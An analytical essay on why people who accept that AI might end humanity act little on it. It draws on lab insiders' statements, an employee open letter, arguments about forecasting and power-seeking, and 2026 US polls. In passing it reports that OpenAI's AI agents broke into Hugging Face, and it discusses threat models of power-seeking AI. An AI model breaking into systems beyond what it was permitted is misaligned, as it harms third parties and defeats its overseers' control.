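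Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no single advance toward AGI would make it respectable to be alarmed, so people who were waiting for a clear signal would wait too long. Grace (2021) explained the idea in terms of common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hundred researchers may each be worried and still keep quiet if each believes that the other ninety-nine would think her a crank.

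Grace doubted that a fire alarm was needed to change this. *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky, points out that people came to worry openly about nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and genetic engineering without any single moment that made it acceptable. Public statements and surveys of researchers can each make worry a little less embarrassing, and people can produce them deliberately.

The comparison with the smoke experiment also depends on the calm people knowing nothing. That was true of the students, and the actors were pretending. But LeCun's calm about AI is an expert opinion, and someone who becomes less worried after hearing him may be reasoning well. Other people's calm is misleading only if they are hiding their doubts or copying one another.

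When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many AI executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*). This is one man's account of private conversations, though two of his colleagues soon publicly supported part of it.

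### Building what one fears

Some heads of AI companies say publicly that the risk is high. In February 2025 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he saw a 20% chance of annihilation. At an Axios event that September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Anthropic has since included "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. In July 2026 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

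All three companies went on building. In a personal post, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, attributed this to commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees were more concerned, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Employees who later spoke anonymously to Axios thought instead that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be right if executives worry about the distant outcome but pay less attention to what is going wrong in the tests.

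Musk gave a different kind of reason when he launched Grok 4 in July 2025. He said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He was acknowledging that AI could turn out badly, but without giving a plan for reducing the risk.

The argument that someone else would build advanced AI anyway, so it had better be us, can be a strategy for reducing risk. Suppose a reckless company working alone would bring a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a careful one would bring 20% if it got there first. If the careful company competes and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 25%. But competition makes both companies hurry. If hurrying adds three percentage points, the risk is 28% and the careful company was right to compete. If it adds eight, the risk is 33% and everyone would be safer if the careful company had stayed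 out.

In general, joining reduces the risk only if

*w* × *a* > *d*

where *w* is the chance that the careful company wins, *a* is how much safer the outcome is if it does, and *d* is the risk that the extra competition adds. (A company at the front may also influence regulation or pay for safety research, which would count in its favour.) Nobody has measured any of these quantities. And every company that thinks itself the most careful can use the same argument, although at most one of them can be right.

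Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to have one, as International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports. This weakens Anthropic's case, because if no company knows how to control such a system, *a* may be close to zero, and joining the race then mostly adds danger. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped people justify pressing on (*Scoop*, 2026). Such fear would make *a* look larger than it is.

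Employees who own shares in AI companies have a strong financial reason to find "better us than them" persuasive. Nolan reports that Anthropic's listing could value it at nearly $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. These employees should be suspicious of how easily they accept the argument, though their financial interest does not make it false.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed down alone would lose the race. The comparison holds only if losing is worse for a company than a higher chance that everyone dies, including its own staff. Someone who really believes that the risk is 25% and that speed increases it might be better off slowing down alone, even for selfish reasons.

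A company that will not stop alone is not clearly in denial by Cohen's standard, because stopping might not end the race. But its leaders could call for limits that bind everyone, which would harm them far less, and if they kept quiet about that too, it would look like denial. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause, and Amodei later published an essay urging the industry to slow its pace. This is evidence of strategy rather than denial. It would be stronger evidence if the companies also said how much extra risk they think they are adding by competing.

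### When insiders speak

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems that do AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

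Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 less than a week later, according to Willison (2026). Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints Andrew Trask's count from the first evening, when the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and they presumably include many people who do no research.

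The signatories did not use the word "extinction" in their statement. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks that AI will probably destroy humanity if companies go on as they are, accused them of "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes. His complaint is close to Cohen's idea of interpretive denial. Zvi agrees that the wording is vaguer than the danger deserves, but defends it because it allowed people with different views of the danger to sign the statement.

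He also took the number of signatures as evidence that support was stronger than people had thought, as we would expect if worried employees had been underestimating how many others were worried. But the letter came only a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack may have worried some signatories enough that they would have signed regardless of what their colleagues did.

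Coxon's resignation in September gives a cleaner example. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. The view count on his post passed 115 million within about a day. Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, and gave his estimate of more than 10% in the same reply. Marks also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

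Neither man presented this as a change of mind. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" it, which suggests that he had held the belief for some time and that Coxon's post made it easier, or more urgent, to say so. If people believe in the risk without feeling it, their conduct should change when the danger starts to feel real. Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits this prediction. He called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. If the cause is social, visible alarm among colleagues should change what people do even when their feelings and their estimates of the risk stay the same. Hubinger's reply fits this second prediction, although he and Marks work on safety and probably had less to lose by speaking than most of their colleagues.

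Not all of the alarm seems to have been a response to Coxon's post. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) notes that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before the post that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, people more senior than Coxon had given the same warning at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg thinks the new warning differed mainly in its reach and in the political climate. Researchers' support for Coxon's warning did not make it acceptable everywhere, and the Pentagon rejected it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

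So far the insiders have changed what they say more than what they build. Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", according to EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning*. In July, Geoff Penington of OpenAI had written, in explaining why he signed the letter, that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

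## The view that the gap is reasonable

Many critics think a sensible person can agree that AI might end humanity and do nothing about it without making a mistake. Anyone who says that people do not feel the danger, or that social pressure keeps them quiet about it, is assuming that they ought to be doing more, and these critics reject that assumption.

### What a yes means

The simplest defence is that people who agree with a pollster have not accepted very much. Their answer has no consequences for them, so few of them work out what it implies. Plenty of people say they are wary of genetically modified food and then eat it, and nobody accuses them of being in denial. They assented to a statement, but their shopping is better evidence of their credence in it.

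People who give a percentage for AI existential risk may mean little more than that they accept the risk. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite her remark in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show how differently people interpret the same number. They think most people lack the training to use very small or very large probabilities in a decision. Someone who says 5% may mean only that doom probably won't happen.

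People's reasons for rejecting a warning also suggest that a yes or no answer is not a reliable sign of what they believe. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, and sorted the reasons of the 342 who did not, some of whom gave several. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, and many of these people named climate change. Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. Smaller groups said that people would stay in control of AI (8.8%), that it had benefits (8.8%) or that it was not capable of such harm (5%).

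Only about a quarter of those who rejected the statement explicitly denied that AI would cause extinction. Several objected mainly to the comparison, like the person who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". The people who said "not yet" fit psychological distance better. Many seemed to think that if today's AI could not cause extinction, nobody needed to worry about it today. Rethink Priorities allows that they may have had unstated reasons, such as expecting enough time to respond later. It also warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may make up a reason when asked.

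This defence works for people who have given the subject a minute's thought, but not for Hinton or Hubinger, who have thought about it for years and still put the risk at 10%. Accepting it also means that campaigners for or against AI regulation cannot treat polls as a mandate, because a yes would mean so little.

### Arguments one cannot fault

Someone who has thought hard about the case for AI doom and cannot find the flaw in it may still be right not to act on it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this kind of caution in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes a friend who complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning that they do not accept a conclusion even when they have a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed, and a few hours later decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

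Suppose a woman with no training in history reads several books with rival theories of the ancient world and finds each of them convincing. She learns that finding a theory convincing is poor evidence that it is right. If she acted on her conviction anyway, she would follow whoever argued best. The 2013 original of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests that holding back in this way may just be compartmentalization, or keeping some beliefs apart from the rest of one's thinking, and that it can be a good thing. On this view, the split between head and gut, which Carlsmith saw as a likely source of error, can also protect people from persuasive but wrong arguments.

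*four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* calls a similar attitude "conservative epistemology", meaning doubt that abstract arguments can support strong conclusions without more directly relevant data. It gives the philosopher David Thorstad as an example of someone with this attitude. The post appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

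Past predictions of doom give people a reason for such doubt. One respondent to the Rethink Priorities survey recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Thorstad gave another example in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert's bioethics podcast. Thorstad said that Yudkowsky once feared self-replicating nanobots would kill everyone, and founded an institute to build a superintelligent machine because he thought nothing else could stop them. Yudkowsky now warns that building such a machine would kill everyone.

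The hosts pointed out that effective altruists had warned about pandemics before Covid, and about AI long before most people worried about it. Thorstad replied that effective altruists had warned of pandemics and AI that could end humanity, and that these more extreme predictions are the ones to check.

But if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so the record would contain only failures however dangerous the past had been. Even a long run of failures leaves some risk. By a rough rule due to the mathematician Laplace, if something has failed to happen *n* times, the chance of it happening next time is 1/(*n* + 2). After a hundred false warnings, that is still about 1%. The rule favours predictions of extinction, because it gives the first one an even chance of being right. But *the basic argument for ai safety* claims that even a 1% chance of developing,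 within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions.

Alexander's defence is also meant for people who cannot judge an argument for themselves. Such people normally rely on experts, whose median estimate in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%, so they need a reason beyond distrust of their own judgement to ignore that estimate.

### Numbers without a basis

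Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody's estimate of extinction risk from AI is reliable enough to guide policy. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or rely on a theory. For asteroids, scientists can do both. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones occur.

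The extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them. Freitas Groff (2023) collected comparison cases in *AI Reference Classes*, but noted that interpreting and combining them required a number of decisions about the data.

Forecasters must then rely on their own judgement, and they disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

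A good track record may not show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and one just as good except that she never gives an event a probability below 1%. If the true chance is one in a million, she overstates it by a factor of ten thousand. Suppose the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is worse.

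That number depends heavily on the set-up. About a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones and every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction, so the objection holds in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and people in AI safety circles can show commitment by giving a high number. The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, adds a statistical reason called the optimizer's curse. When people rank dangers by rough estimates, the one at the top is often there because its estimate was too high. Suppose ten dangers each have a true probability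 of 2%, and each estimate is equally likely to come out at 1% or 3%. The highest estimate will almost always be 3%. The curse is strongest for the most uncertain dangers, which include AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

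Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, points out in her reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), that "negligible" is itself a vague estimate. She also argues that numbers let people follow how opinion changes. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while the press was giving contradictory answers. Russia invaded on 24 February. But invasions have many precedents, so this does not show that the same people can forecast extinction.

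Another of her examples is a stronger argument for using numbers than she intended. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely".

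A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested that if nobody can show that the risk is high, nobody can show that it is low either. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be the true figure should act as if it were about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding what a government may do, but it doesn't help estimate how likely extinction is.

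### How much power an AI would want

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the main argument behind the estimates, which is that a capable AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help AI systems with many different goals, that many of them would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The fear of extinction depends on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments do not establish it.

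He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that cared slightly too much about green tea would have the wrong goals without being a threat to anyone. It would be dangerous in the way people fear only if it cared so little about humanity that it would accept humanity's ruin to get what it wanted.

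The known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal are mild. One program, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused for what he considered the right moral reasons.

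But a model's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of what it will do. The month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and those agents could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. The attack weakens the comparison with a person whose scruples keep him from robbing banks, but it does not establish the last claim, because it was much closer to robbing a bank than to taking over the world.

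Thorstad's paper criticises arguments for a high risk, but refuting those arguments doesn't show that their conclusion is improbable. He gave Pierson and Gibert separate reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. Many species last for millions of years, and he knows of only one mammal that disease has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. Closer study has also made it look unlikely that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change or nuclear war would kill everyone. He complains that effective altruists have responded by shifting their worry to the dangers with the least evidence, such as AI, when they should have become less worried overall.

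The hosts suggested that this pattern might be reasonable. If people can study the familiar dangers and rule them out, any remaining risk must come from dangers that nobody can study properly. Thorstad agreed, but said that the remaining risk might be small. His inference is sound if the same habit of exaggeration produced all of these fears. Otherwise, the fact that an asteroid is unlikely to kill us is weak evidence about the danger of building machines cleverer than ourselves, which no other species has done.

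### Doubting the remedy

Someone can accept a 10% risk and still oppose every proposal for reducing it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader of their essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which they can't work out from an overall probability. If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk from asteroids would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect them. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction may be assuming that governments will step in.

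Doubting that the proposed restrictions would work is a strong defence of the gap, because a person can doubt this without misjudging the danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would backfire is also a forecast about extinction, and it rests on no more past cases than the forecasts they reject. Hickman asks how much they think restrictions would raise the risk. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and thinks no existing proposal would help also has good reason to look for a better one.

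Others think the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. One respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey thought AI might improve humanity's chances of survival. This argument is easier to defend if the risk is 0.1% than if it is 10%. It also depends on whether a given measure would destroy the benefits or only delay them.

### People who need help now

Thorstad admires effective altruists for giving money to fight malaria and poverty, but he regrets that many have turned to dangers in the distant future. He asked Pierson and Gibert to imagine a rich foundation during the Great Depression that locks its granary to save its resources for future people. The foundation does not know what to answer when the hungry bang on the doors and ask what it will do for those future people.

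The hosts said that preventing the Second World War would have been extremely valuable. Thorstad answered that few Americans expected it, and that rich donors of the time might well have spent their money on eugenics. He also thinks that lobbying about extinction caused a backlash that made it harder to regulate deepfake pornography and fraud. Pierson was not convinced, because she thought the other risks of AI got plenty of attention.

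Among people who rejected the 2023 statement, 43.3% of the younger half said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

But extinction would also kill people who are alive today. A 1% chance of it happening in their lifetimes means 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. So a person who cares only about those already living still needs some other reason to ignore the risk, such as believing that it is far below 1% or that money can do little to reduce it. Thorstad thinks the risk is low and much of the work on it achieves little, so his position is consistent. Someone who accepts a 10% risk cannot simply adopt his conclusion. The argument is also mainly about how to spend money and researchers' time. Slowing AI development would divert little money from malaria nets, though it might delay treatments that sick people need.

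### When fear exaggerates

Psychology also gives reasons to expect some people to take the risk too seriously. People sometimes feel so strongly about an outcome that they pay little attention to how likely it is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect". He worries that it leads governments to adopt costly rules against frightening but improbable dangers.

Rottenstreich and Hsee's shock experiment shows how large the error can be. People offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. At the second rate, avoiding the 1% chance was worth about ten cents, so they offered roughly seventy times too much.

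Some people who worry about AI, or used to, have noticed other biases in themselves. *three biases that made me believe in ai risk* says the danger was tempting to believe in because it would give "objective significance to my life". The post also notes that people write the number of possible future lives as a power of ten but write probabilities as percentages. A probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, so they choose a larger one. *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) expresses unease about social pressure in the writer's circle. These are personal accounts, as Carlsmith's was, and they suggest that a person's feelings can also make the risk look larger than it is.

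Films may have a similar effect, since people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 2.9% of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, and some of them thought it explained why other people were afraid. The survey did not test whether this explanation was right. A familiar film can also make the danger look silly, as *I, Robot* did for Carlsmith.

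### Diagnosing an opponent

Telling someone that she has watched too many films is a way of diagnosing her, and so is telling her that she is in denial. C. S. Lewis used the term "Bulverism" for arguing this way, where someone assumes that his opponent is wrong and explains how she came to be wrong without showing that she is.

A diagnosis of why someone makes a claim is evidence when we are relying on their word. Suppose a researcher would have an 80% chance of warning us if AI were dangerous, and a 20% chance if it were not. Her warning should then multiply the odds of danger by four. But if we learn that social pressure would give her an 80% chance of warning us in either case, her warning is no evidence either way, and we should return to the odds we gave before she spoke, not go below them. The same applies to an expert whose salary would make him say that AI is safe whether it is or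 not.

If she also gives an argument we can check, her motives matter much less. Thorstad's distinction between wanting power and taking all of it would be just as good whatever his motives for making it.

The diagnosis also needs some support beyond the disagreement itself. A survey could test Narayanan and Kapoor's point about who becomes an AI researcher. The claim that calm people cannot face the thought of extinction is much harder to test if the only sign of this is their calm. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out because of where they place the burden of proof. Anyone estimating the likelihood of extinction has to consider biases in both directions.

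Thorstad read Pierson and Gibert a letter from a journal editor who had rejected his paper on power-seeking AI. The editor worried that publishing even a rebuttal of the arguments might lend them legitimacy. Thorstad said many colleagues see his work as debunking conspiracy theories, which they consider useful but out of place in a philosophy journal. Pierson pointed out that some leading philosophers take these ideas seriously, and Thorstad agreed, naming Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers. When editors reject a refutation of a view because they consider the view a conspiracy theory, they make it harder to find out whether it is wrong.

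Thorstad said that within an hour, his conversations with effective altruists usually reach a point where both sides agree that there is not much evidence, he finds the claim crazy, they find it plausible, and nobody has any reasons left to give. Diagnosing why people find the claim plausible or crazy is most useful at that point, because each side is relying on its own sense of what is plausible. It matters whether that sense comes from knowledge of how AI systems behave, or from films, friends and a lifetime in which the world has not ended.

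## What surveys show about likelihood, nearness and priority

Surveys can show how many people accept that AI might end humanity, how soon they expect it, and whether those who think it likely also treat it as important. In American polls from 2026, the share who accept the danger ranges from 27% to 73%. Differences in question wording probably explain most of that variation.

### Risk, concern and likelihood

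The highest figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University, which polled 1,202 people and published the results on 30 September, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". These answers measure worry about a possibility, so they don't show how likely or how near respondents think it is. Someone could be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, or unconcerned about an extinction they think fairly likely in the distant future.

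In an online poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these up and wrote that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the result more carefully, as 63% who see at least a "moderate risk". Two in five of that 63% chose moderate risk, which could mean a 30% chance to one person and a 1% chance to another.

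The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. This is closer to a credence, because "likely" suggests a high probability, but voters did not have to give a number. The poll came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the figure might have been higher in September.

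People who fear for human survival do not all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus may want strict limits on who can use AI rather than a halt in its development. In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Harm to people can fall far short of extinction, so this result can't be combined with the others.

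Americans' general opinion of AI seems to have changed little over the summer. In a Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the poll's margin of error. Neither question was about extinction, and fear of that may have risen more.

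### Soon, or one day

The questions behind the 63%, 73% and 27% figures didn't specify a date. Politico wrote "one day", and Quinnipiac asked about "future AI systems". Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 would give the same answer, so these polls can't show whether people treat the risk as distant.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what effect AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Of those who answered, 42% expected a negative effect, 18% a positive one and 32% an equal mixture. But those who expected a negative effect may have been thinking of unemployment or bad schoolwork, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about extinction.

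In a 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty years. If people answered consistently, most of those who saw a serious danger within fifty years did not see one within ten. Rethink Priorities also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's harms in their daily lives. When asked about the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic.

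These figures may mean that people accepted the risk but thought it was far off. A simpler possible explanation is that most people in 2023 thought AI was a minor danger and saw no reason to worry about it every day. The figures may also be badly out of date, because AI has improved so much since then. Repeating the question with the same two periods would show whether people now expect the danger sooner.

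An event can also seem remote because people can't picture it, as construal level theory predicts. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, for an article on its AI poll with the research centre NORC. His main worry was losing his job, and he said he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the I-35 motorway day and night. When he talked about AI killing everybody, he brought up the film *Terminator* and said "I don't know where it's going to land". He gave no probability for either, so he may have found job loss easier to picture, more likely, or both.

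### Slow down, pause or stop

Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI in so many ways that supporters of almost any policy can cite a favourable result. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the Reuters/Ipsos poll covered 1,277 adults and ended on 20 September. The AP-NORC results appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Common Dreams reported a September poll by Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

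Two polls from late 2025 help show whether the events of 2026 changed opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters.

| Poll | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
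| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pausing the development of more advanced AI, or continuing | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
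| AP-NORC, 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favour |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

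Support for a halt was lowest when people could choose to slow down instead. Quinnipiac offered that milder option, and it presumably drew many people who would have chosen a pause over carrying on as before. CBS News likewise concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Under the bill in the Data for Progress poll, the pause would last only until a regulator had set rules, so people may have been agreeing to the rules more than to the pause.

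Most respondents still favoured caution when pollsters mentioned international competition. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. A Fox News poll had found a similar split nine months earlier. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But the questions did not include personal drawbacks, such as a smaller pension or a delayed medical treatment. A fair test of support for drastic measures would include them.

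These results weaken the claim that people who accept the risk find drastic measures too extreme. About half of Americans, and more in some polls, say they would support a pause. Support was already high in autumn 2025, before this year's incidents. The public seems keener on slowing down than the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Only 34% of those researchers preferred a slower global pace, although they answered a different question almost two years earlier.

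### What two totals cannot show

In Politico's survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk without backing a pause. This doesn't necessarily mean that many people fail to act on their beliefs, because all of the 15% could be among the 22% who said they didn't know whether to pause. In that case, nobody who saw at least a moderate risk would have wanted development to continue.

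The same totals are also consistent with the opposite. All of the 31% who wanted development to continue might have seen at least a moderate risk. All, some or none of the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain might have backed a pause. Finding out requires a cross-tabulation, which counts how the people who gave each answer to one question answered the other.

Blaze Media breaks down Politico's results only by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election. Among voters on the left, 72% saw at least a moderate risk and 58% wanted a pause, compared with 61% and 44% of those on the right. Voters on the left could have been more willing to pause because they saw more risk. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown, so his supporters might have been less willing whatever they thought of the risk. The share who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity was 17% on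 both sides, although support for a pause differed by 14 points.

The Argument cross-tabulated belief in extinction with voters' priorities, but not with support for a pause. Of all voters surveyed, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and named AI. Another 4% or so must have named AI without expecting extinction, since 6% named it overall. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly 7% of those who expected extinction and between 5% and 6% of everyone else.

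Expecting extinction thus seems to have made little difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue. But the numbers are small, and because of rounding the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is also too strong, since a voter who ranks AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, still cares about it a good deal.

Still, this is more direct evidence of a gap between belief and action than any comparison of totals, because the same people answered both questions. Someone who really believes that extinction is likely within her lifetime would probably not rank two other issues above it. A respondent who did may expect extinction only in several centuries, think that no politician can prevent it, or have said "likely" without meaning much by it. The poll results don't show which of these reasons applies.

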